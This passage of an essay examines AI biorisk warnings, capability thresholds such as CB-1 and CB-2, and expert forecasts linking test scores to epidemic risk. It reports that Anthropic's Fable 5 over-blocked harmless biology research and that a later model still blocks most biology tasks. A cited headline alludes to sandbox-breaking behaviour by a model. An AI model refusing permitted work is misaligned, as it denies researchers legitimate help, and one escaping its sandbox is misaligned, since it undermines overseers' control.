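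Amodei kept giving the warning. When he published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning about biological and chemical weapons for years. About seven weeks before the window closed, Quiroz (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported a joint warning to Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to design and create. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that within four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that they had made similar gains in biology. If so, his extrapolation was a good forecast of general progress, but this would not show that a model could supply every missing step or that people could carry the steps out.

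The guardrails condition causes a different problem, because it was only partly met. By July 2023, Anthropic had already trained its public model to refuse harmful requests and had added filters. But according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most biological design tools, which are specialised AI programs for biologists, are open-source and lack guardrails. Forecasters normally cancel a conditional forecast when its condition fails. Here the condition failed only in part, so a supporter can say that safeguards prevented the danger, and a critic can say that unprotected tools were available all along and no catastrophe followed.

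It is also unclear what Amodei thought guardrails would prevent. Read literally, he said that without them the systems would be *able* to fill in the pieces. But refusals and filters change what a user can get out of a model and leave most of its underlying ability in place. He may have meant that without guardrails the public could get the pieces from the systems, which is a separate claim and needs its own test.

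Blumenthal's version is easier to judge. If he meant that an AI-assisted biological catastrophe would happen within two years, the absence of any publicly known one by July 2025 counts against him, but not against Amodei, who had not forecast an attack.

### A version that someone could score

Here is how the claim might have looked in July 2023 if Amodei had wanted others to check it. The numbers are invented, since he gave none.

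> There is a 20% chance that, by 25 July 2026, at least one American company will have trained a general AI model that, with its safeguards off, raises the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory project by at least 20 percentage points. The novices are science graduates with no laboratory experience beyond their degree. They are compared with similar graduates who have the internet, textbooks and journals but no AI model. The claim is true if an evaluator independent of the company finds a difference that large in a randomised trial, with at least 100 people in each group, on a model that existed by that date. It is false if every such trial finds a smaller difference, and void if nobody has completed such a trial by 31 January 2027.

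The actor is chosen from Righetti's lowest class of attacker, people with at most an undergraduate degree. A claim about trained biologists would need a different trial. The baseline includes textbooks and journals because 1a3orn was right to ask about them. If the comparison group had only a search engine, a model could look dangerous for repeating what is in any university library.

The proxy task replaces the "missing pieces". A panel of biologists would choose a harmless project that needs similar skills and set the rules for success before the trial. It could publish the project and the results but keep its reasons for choosing the project confidential, because those reasons would reveal which skills an attacker most needs. Outsiders would have to trust the panel's choice, but they had to take far more on trust from Anthropic in 2023. The panel could reduce the need for trust further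 by giving its reasons to a government agency before the trial, much as Keim wanted to do with the botulinum sequence.

With 100 people in each group, chance is unlikely to decide the result. Suppose 10% of the unaided novices succeed. If the model really raises this to 20%, the trial has only about a 2% chance of showing a gain of 20 points or more. If the model raises it to exactly 30%, the trial would show a gain that large about half the time, so people will probably dispute results for models near the 20-point threshold.

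If the model is tested with its safeguards off, the forecast no longer needs the condition about guardrails. Whether the public can get the same help becomes a separate claim with its own probability. Amodei might have said that, if such a model existed, there was a 30% chance that people could also download a comparable one, or use it without effective safeguards, by the same date. The chance of both would be 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Senators could have seen from the two figures how much of the danger depended on rules about release, which is the point Amodei was making with his condition.

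The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. Completing a harmless project doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, and the trial doesn't measure how many people would want to. Testing the claim is also expensive, because 200 people need laboratory space and supervision. Scoring written plans, as RAND did, costs less but would leave out the practical skill that may be the main obstacle. If no one pays for a trial, the claim is void, so a company that preferred not to know the result would have a reason not to fund one. This is a good argument for the public funding Amodei asked for.

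A more serious objection is that in 2023 he may not have had an honest number to give. But he was already asking Congress to act on his estimate, and the word "substantial" only hid how uncertain it was. He could have given a range, or said that his colleagues' figures ran from 5% to 50%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and 0.16. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but if Anthropic had published a forecast like this every year from 2023, readers in 2026 would have had the beginnings of a track record. Anthropic could have done this without releasing anything from the six-month study.

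## How OpenAI and Anthropic announced that a threshold was near or reached

Amodei's 2023 warning gave a date but no standard for deciding when a model had filled in the "missing pieces". By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both had written standards based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer says in advance that it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A company can then warn the public that its models are near a threshold without describing a weapon or naming a date. Both companies did this for biology in May and June 2025, and neither said outright that one of its models had crossed the threshold.

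### OpenAI expects "High"

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the level it calls High. A footnote defined a High model as one that could give "meaningful assistance" to novices with "basic relevant training", enabling them to make a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk, so the warning concerned what a model could do without its safeguards.

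The post gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, came closest to giving one when he said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. OpenAI rated o3, one of its reasoning models, below that level. Heidecke tied his forecast to product releases, whose timing outsiders did not know and OpenAI could change.

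OpenAI said it was holding back "sensitive details that could help bad actors get around our safeguards". That is a good reason not to reveal how its filters work, but it doesn't explain why the post had no test results. OpenAI already publishes some of these in its system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that developers issue with their models. Readers of the post could not tell how far o3 fell short of High, or what result would count as reaching it.

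OpenAI wrote that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and could not definitively predict misuse. If it has misjudged which steps are hardest for novices, a model could do well on every test and still give them little help. Laboratory studies of novices doing harmless proxy tasks would check some of these assumptions. OpenAI said it was investing in such studies but was adding safeguards without waiting for the results.

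On 17 July, 29 days after the post, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks, and treated it as High as a precaution. It is debatable whether this fulfilled the June forecast, because OpenAI had predicted that models would reach High, and a company can treat a model as High without knowing that it has reached that level. OpenAI also makes that decision itself, so the forecast was partly about its own behaviour. Still, anyone who took "upcoming" to mean years was wrong about how soon OpenAI would start treating models as High.

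News reports soon dropped the words "basic relevant training". Axios wrote of people "without a background in biology". Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (2025), used three versions: "no scientific background" in the summary at the top, "little to no scientific expertise" in the first sentence, and "limited scientific knowledge" further down. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) used "relatively little scientific knowledge". The headlines were more restrained than Fortune's summary. OpenAI was partly to blame, because it had put the definition in a footnote and used the phrase "people with minimal expertise" in the main text.

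The loose wording exaggerates both the number of potential attackers and the ability of the model. Far more people have no scientific background than have basic training in biology, and a model would have to be much better to get people without a scientific background through the same work. Nolan's summary also described High as OpenAI's highest risk tier, but the company has a higher one, Critical, which it has since applied to a model's cyber abilities.

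### Anthropic cannot rule it out

About four weeks before OpenAI's post, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included classifiers (separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. A model reaches the threshold for these protections if it can "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical background in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

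Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 met this description. Its rules required ASL-3 for any model at the threshold and any model not yet shown to be far enough below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had been far enough below. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet on some proxy tasks and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need" for the stricter protections. Its announcement added that it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

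Anthropic also declined to say which threats it had prioritised, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse", which is the argument from attention hazard. It said only that the work involved needs a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails.

Within a month, journalists were reporting Anthropic's precaution as a finding about what the model could do. SiliconANGLE wrote that the ASL-3 label meant Opus 4 was "powerful enough to potentially be used in the creation of bioweapons", and Nolan wrote that models at this level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had encouraged this reading. He told TIME that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Longterm Wiki's copy of the TIME article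 quotes him as saying, of a user trying to make a dangerous virus, that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

### "Has", "may have" and "cannot be shown to lack"

These phrases describe different things, though they sound like degrees of the same worry. "The model has the ability" is a claim about the model. "It may have the ability" describes the speaker's uncertainty, and could mean a probability of 2% or 90%. "We cannot show that it lacks the ability" describes the evidence, and can be true of a model that lacks the ability if the tests are poor.

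Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards to any model that would enable at least 25% of untrained pranksters to make a convincing crop circle. It gives its model to ten pranksters, and all ten fail. If the true success rate were 25%, all ten would fail about 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). That is slightly above the 5% that researchers conventionally allow, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Zero successes is the lowest possible result, so no trial of ten people could have ruled it out. Suppose instead that 100 pranksters try and ten succeed. If the true rate were 25%, ten or fewer would succeed far less than 1% of the time, so the developer can announce that the model is below the threshold, despite the ten successes.

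Tests can also become too easy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the ability before testing, and every model with the ability passes the test. If 30% of models without it also pass, a pass raises the probability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%. If all models without it pass, the probability stays at 10%. The developer can truthfully say after a pass on either test that it cannot rule out the ability, even though the second test gave it no new information.

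| Statement | Example | What it implies about the date |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | The ability had not arrived in this developer's models by then. |
| We cannot show that it lacks the ability | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The developer can no longer give an all-clear. The ability may have arrived already or be years away. |
| It may have the ability | Kaplan's "might be possible" | Nothing, until somebody attaches a probability. |
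| It has the ability | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The ability had arrived by then, and possibly much earlier. |

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has good reason to add safeguards. Acting on a fairly low probability makes sense because it is better to annoy some biologists with unnecessary filters than to risk contributing to a catastrophe. But a decision made this way is very weak evidence of when AI gained the ability.

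### CB-1: how a precaution became a finding

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use the threshold CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. CB-1 is roughly the 2025 threshold without radiological and nuclear weapons. The definitions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 compare with OpenAI's as follows.

| | OpenAI's High | Anthropic's CB-1 | Anthropic's CB-2 |
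|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Novices with basic relevant training | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What they can do | Create biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Develop and deploy new weapons |
| How much the model helps | "Meaningful assistance" | "Significantly" | Enough to replace scarce, world-leading specialists |
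| Harm | No size stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Potential for catastrophic harm |
| Numerical standard | None | None | None |

Anthropic's statements about CB-1 gradually became firmer. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the threshold, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*. In June, Anthropic said it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but admitted that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes. It used the same wording for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The first of these statements that was plainly about what a model can do came on 1 September, when Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

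If that judgement is right, and if CB-1 is equivalent to the 2025 threshold, Anthropic's models gained the ability within the 18 months after February 2025. The company never announced that a model had crossed the threshold, and no single result seems to have persuaded it. In June it said that strong results across its tests would make it classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Some of those tests can no longer be used to show that a model is below the threshold. For example, experts had averaged 22% on a set of virology questions with images, while the four models with scores in Anthropic's June card all got between 47% and 57%.

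Within months, Anthropic also treated one of its cheaper models as having CB-1 capabilities. In June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. The change came with the next version, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### CB-2: "near the border"

A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners and had the relevant safeguards lifted. The company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but also wrote that the unsafeguarded model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon.

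The two statements are consistent, because a model can make a team faster and more likely to succeed without replacing its best scientist. But someone told only that Mythos 5 was below the threshold would probably not guess that it could help a team this way. Anthropic called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for previous models and put Mythos 5 "near the border".

Its strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

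Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the exercise is too small to show that. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. A bigger problem is that every team had the model, so nobody measured the specialists' advantage without it. The figure of 72.5 days is an estimate by people who never watched anyone do the work unaided.

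The opposing evidence was mostly expert opinion. Testers found that the model seldom produced new ideas and accepted plans even after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work, because that would have required making them. The researchers who stopped at a list of 40,000 molecules had faced the same limit.

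In 2025, Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, so it acted as if the model had crossed it. For CB-2, however, it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold because it was not convinced that the model was above it. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement will bias such verdicts towards "not crossed", and it proposes intermediate warning levels. Although the public news was that the model had not crossed the threshold, the verdict mattered less in practice than this argument suggests, because Anthropic still gave Fable 5 new classifiers to restrict advanced biology research.

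### A threshold that moved

Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before it judged Mythos 5. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, found the revision in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic released just before Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one required a model that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the revision a clarification, but the contents page of its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among the changes to its policy.

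The new wording is more specific, which is an improvement, but it also looks harder to meet. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 could materially increase an expert team's chances of success, which might well have met a definition based on *helping* such teams. Anthropic reported only its verdict under the new definition, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the verdict would have been different under the old one.

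Later cards have not made the threshold any clearer. The newest covers Mythos 5.2 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody knew what result would have changed that conclusion. He had made a related criticism in February in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he supported that model's release under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process for judging thresholds was breaking down.

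The published numbers do not help much. In the November exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without Mythos 5.2. The corresponding figure was 72.5 days for Mythos 5 in June and 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. These differences more likely reflect different tasks than a sharp fall and partial recovery in AI assistance, since the June teams worked on a crop disease and some of the November teams on viruses that infect bacteria. No report in the November exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is more reassuring, but Anthropic has not said what score would worry it.

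### Thresholds as a public vocabulary

Despite these faults, a threshold works very well as a public warning. When a company says that a model has CB-1 capabilities, the public learns who might gain an ability and roughly how bad the result could be, without attackers learning a method. The announcement also commits the company to act, which Amodei's "substantial risk" statement did not.

Anthropic's cards give more detail than the verdict alone. In the June card, the company rated the model's help at different stages of weapons work, whereas in 2025 it had declined even to say which threats it had in mind. These ratings make the verdict more convincing, but they come close to the list of steps that Anthropic had good reason to withhold in 2023.

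The vocabulary is least useful for comparing companies. OpenAI's High refers to creating a threat, while CB-1 also requires deploying a weapon with catastrophic potential, so a model could be High and fall short of CB-1. "Meaningful" and "significantly" could each mean a rise of 5 or 50 percentage points in a novice's chance of success. Each company also judges its own models against its own definition. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The public had depended on the company for both the first assessment and the correction.

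Two easy changes would make these announcements more informative. First, a company could publish the probability that a model meets its definition of a threshold. A statement like "We put the chance that Mythos 5 meets CB-2 at 30%" wouldn't help an attacker, and it would let readers distinguish a 5% chance from a 60% chance, since "cannot rule out" covers both. Second, when a company rewords a threshold, it could report its verdicts under both the old and new definitions for a year.

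### Are the warnings advertising?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they warn about, and saying that a model might help someone build a weapon also implies that it is powerful. A warning with no date or number is unlikely to embarrass the company that issues it. Such warnings may also encourage regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

The timing of some announcements adds to the suspicion. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 shortly before it sold shares to the public, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* noted. On 30 November, soon after the listing, the company said it would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to strengthen safety. Its shares were up 8%, according to the Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. One day's trading is weak evidence of why the shares rose,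 but the delay evidently did not put investors off.

The best reply is that the safeguards lose the companies business. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable 5 blocked so much harmless biology that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Even after further loosening, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). A company that only wanted to sound impressive could have issued the warning without the filters. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because a blocked customer gets an answer from a less capable Claude model, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

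In September 2026, Anthropic also reported apparent misuse, saying it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is some evidence that the danger is more than a sales pitch, but the claim again comes from the company, and much legitimate research "could support" a weapon.

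Commercial motives can also favour quieter warnings. By 2026, declaring CB-1 added little burden for Anthropic, because the safeguards it called for had been in place since Opus 4. Declaring CB-2 would have meant saying that the model could replace world-leading weapons experts. Anthropic would have had trouble defending the release if it had said that, because it conceded in June that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the unsafeguarded model, for instance by theft. A company guided by its sales would therefore announce CB-1 readily and keep finding that its models fell just short of CB-2.

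Anthropic's announcements fit that description, but they fit equally well with honest testers watching their models pass an easier threshold and approach a harder one. Anthropic could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing the results that would make it declare CB-2 before it tests its next model. It could state them as scores and success rates on harmless exercises like the crop-disease one, with some teams working without the model for comparison.

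## Forecasts that tie test results to the yearly risk of an epidemic

The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use describe how much a model could help someone make a weapon. They include no estimate of the probability that anyone will cause an epidemic with that help, or of how much that probability rises when a new model does well on a test. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine capacity to pay for needs both numbers.

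In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how AI test results would change the yearly risk of an epidemic. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered again for 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had achieved a particular result, such as a score on a test, in the first quarter of 2026.

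### What the forecasters answered

The median expert put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts' forecasts rose by about as much in some of the other scenarios, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the organisation that ran the study, reports that 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

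Another scenario assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% in that scenario. That fell to only 0.4% if companies that sell synthetic genetic material were also legally required to screen their customers and orders, and AI companies defended their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Together, the two measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. This comparison gives legislators an estimate of how much their decisions could affect the risk.

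The summary's key findings omit a condition stated further down, that frontier models would also have to be proprietary, with no publicly downloadable weights. A minister who read only the key findings could support open-weight models and still expect the 0.4% forecast to hold.

The participants also forecast when AI would reach each result, and they did badly. Most expected the VCT result after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thought AI had probably met another of the conditions too, on long written questions about biological threats.

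Some of this error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the human standard only after they had the forecasts, so participants had to guess how well the best team would do as well as how fast AI would improve. Someone who overestimated the virologists would have chosen too late a date even with a perfect forecast of AI progress.

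### A test score as a resolution criterion

A test score provides the standard that Amodei's "missing pieces" lacked. If forecasters name the test, the version and the human score to beat before anyone runs the model, people who disagree about other things can still agree on whether it has passed. They learn no virology from the score, because nobody can work out a laboratory method from "45% correct". The test itself is also fairly safe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for an AI model called Beam, reports that the test's designers left out explicitly hazardous material.

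A score becomes less safe if developers break it down by topic, since the breakdown would resemble the list of steps Anthropic withheld in 2023. Beam's developers also used a test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons. An overall score on that test is harmless, but publishing the list of pathogens would create an attention hazard.

The VCT score does not measure most of the steps between a correct answer and an epidemic. A person using the model would still have to describe the problem properly, obtain materials, do the work by hand, avoid the police and want to kill people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that the VCT measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a confident claim in this field needs a sound account of how AI would raise the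 risk and a robust way to test it. It found the existing studies "nascent" and often speculative. A VCT score is good evidence about one step in such an account.

Even "better than the experts on the VCT" can mean several things. Beam took only the text questions, because 172 of the 279 questions need images. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text questions, so a model could beat that average and still get three-quarters of them wrong. A developer's report that its model beat 21.1% also does not show that the model can match the best of five teams.

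### How the two percentages limit each other

The study calls 0.3% the "baseline", but it is not the risk without AI's help. It is the median expert's overall forecast for 2028, so it already allows for the chance that AI would pass the test. For any one consistent forecaster, the overall risk is an average of the risks in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

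Here p is the chance that AI reaches the result in time, and r is the risk if it does not. Since p × 1.5% cannot be more than 0.3%, p cannot be more than 20%. It can be 20% only if r is zero, which would mean that nobody could cause such an epidemic in 2028 unless AI had passed the test. If r is a more believable 0.25%, p is 4%.

A low p is consistent with the forecast that AI would pass the test after 2030, and it shows how much the 0.3% depended on that forecast. Someone who held both numbers was mostly estimating the risk if AI had not passed the test by early 2026.

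But perhaps nobody in the study held both numbers. They are medians, and researchers find a median by lining up everyone's answers to one question and taking the middle one. The person in the middle for one question may be at the end of the line for another. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

| | Chance that AI passes | Risk if it passes | Risk if it does not | Overall risk |
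|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Ben | 4% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| Chloe | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.3% |

One person could not consistently give the answers in the bottom row, because a 50% chance of a 1.5% risk contributes 0.75%, which is more than the overall 0.3%. Yet the medians match the study's 0.3% and 1.5% even though two of the three forecasters think that AI has an even chance of passing. The 20% limit therefore applies to individuals and doesn't constrain the group's medians much. Researchers could publish each participant's answers anonymously, including p, so that readers can check them for consistency without helping an attacker.

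### What changes when a model passes

Perrigo (2025), in the TIME column *In the Loop*, wrote that recent AI developments could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The study's fivefold difference is between two forecasts for 2028, not between two years. The same people made both forecasts at the same time, one for the world in general and one for a world in which AI had passed a test.

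Now that the condition has come true, the 1.5% forecast applies only if the forecaster has learned nothing else. Experts who imagined a model that could match the top team presumably imagined it having other abilities too. Suppose that one expert gives such a model an 80% chance of also being a good laboratory coach for beginners. She puts the yearly risk at 1.8% if it is and 0.3% if it isn't, so her conditional forecast is 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3%, or 1.5%. Then a model passes, but she sees evidence that models can do well on the test and still coach badly, so she lowers the 80% to 20%. Her forecast is now 0.2 × 1.8% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.6%, which doesn't contradict her earlier forecast.

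Most of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028 after they saw the results of a laboratory trial.

AI that passed as early as April 2025 will have had almost three years to improve and spread by 2028, which should raise the risk. But developers and governments will also have had longer to respond, and both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards within months. If the forecasters were wrong by five years or more about when AI would pass, they may have been just as wrong about what passing would mean.

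The increases in risk forecast for different scenarios can't simply be added together. Experts who imagined a model good enough to meet one condition probably assumed that it would meet the other as well, so each forecast already includes much of the same danger. If AI has met two conditions that each raised the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%, adding the two increases to get 2.7% would count that shared danger twice.

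The risk forecast is nearly impossible to check, because 0.3% and 1.5% both make a year without such an epidemic very likely. If two forecasters gave these figures every year, about 250 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the record favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. Within months, people could check the date on which AI passed the test, but a health ministry cares about the epidemic, and only the experts' judgement connects the two.

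### From novices' success to a yearly probability

Righetti, one of the study's authors, tried to make that judgement easier to inspect. His GovAI report on lone attackers breaks it into six parameters, so a critic can dispute one number without rejecting the whole estimate. The model sorts people into trained laboratory biologists, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else, and uses these quantities:

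- A is the number of people of a given type.
- L is the share of them who could make a virus of the stated complexity in a laboratory.
- O is the share whom somebody would catch or stop.
- R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

For small risks, the yearly probability of an epidemic is roughly

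P = E × the sum, over the three types, of A × L × (1 − O) × R.

Multiplying P by D gives the expected deaths per year. Righetti ran simulations across a range of values for these inputs, so multiplying his rounded central values does not exactly reproduce his published results.

A laboratory trial with novices would mainly help estimate L. Righetti supposes that AI raises L from about 1% to 11% for the 20 million or so science and engineering graduates who are not trained biologists, which increases the number with the skill from 200,000 to 2.2 million. He also doubles R for this group, from about 0.03 to 0.06 attempts per million capable people per year. Together, these changes multiply the group's contribution to the risk by 22. For trained biologists, he doubles L and keeps R the same, so their contribution only doubles.

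These changes produce Righetti's sevenfold rise in the total risk, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. The contribution of everyone outside biology rises at least twentyfold, so trained biologists must account for most of the risk beforehand for the total to rise only sevenfold. By the same arithmetic, they account for about a fifth of it afterwards. With AI, most of the risk in this model therefore comes from people outside biology, whom there was previously little reason to watch.

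Because the forecast multiplies its parameters, halving any of them halves the answer. AI changes L most, and researchers can estimate it in a trial with a harmless proxy task. R is much harder to estimate because attempts are so rare, and it matters a good deal. If Righetti had not doubled R for people outside biology, the risk would have risen only four- or fivefold. He gives E a central estimate of 20% and a range of 10% to 40%, which could halve or double the answer. D has the widest range, from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, but it affects only the expected deaths.

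Righetti estimates that deaths from such attacks would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are averages over many years, nearly all of which would have no such deaths. He values the increase at about $100 billion a year, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". If AI also helped people discover dangerous viruses, his estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below the 0.15% and 1.0% in Righetti's full report. However, the abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, so people citing the work may report different findings.

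The median expert's estimate of 1.25% if half of non-experts could make an influenza virus also supports Righetti's 1.0%, but less than the closeness of the two numbers suggests. Righetti worked on both studies, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run his survey of reviewers. The experts were also asked a different question, about a far larger gain in ability and any epidemic that people cause, not only attacks by individuals. They should therefore have given a much higher number if they shared Righetti's assumptions.

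A common objection is that multiplying six guesses only produces another guess that looks precise. Righetti mentions experts who used similar models and reached very different conclusions. Fouchier, who made the airborne bird flu virus, was on one side of such a dispute about laboratory accidents. Righetti responds by putting a copy of the model online, where readers can enter their own numbers. This helps people find out what they disagree about, but not who is right about R.

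Under the model, counting failed attacks could provide evidence sooner. If one attack in five causes an epidemic, a 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic implies about a 5% yearly chance of an attack, or one roughly every 20 years. At the original 0.15%, there would be an attack roughly every 130 years. Governments could publish the number of failed attacks without describing any of them, and two or three within a decade would be strong evidence that the yearly risk of an epidemic was no longer 0.15%.

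### The question that a tournament set apart

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, took more care over information hazards and learned less as a result. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast catastrophes, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers feared written arguments about the worst pathogens could be hazardous. They therefore removed questions about whether a pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, from the main tournament. Participants answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

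The median superforecaster put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%, while the median biorisk expert put it at 3%. For extinction, their estimates were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. Over the tournament, the superforecasters had lowered their extinction estimate about tenfold, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. Without written reasons, readers cannot tell why the groups disagreed or whether the superforecasters had learned something or missed something. The expert figures are also uncertain because only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey.

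The median biorisk expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, which is also odd given a 3% chance of a catastrophe thousands of times larger. The experts may have expected the danger to come after 2050, or from an accident. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself, or may not have connected the two questions. A few sentences of explanation from each expert would probably have shown which it was.

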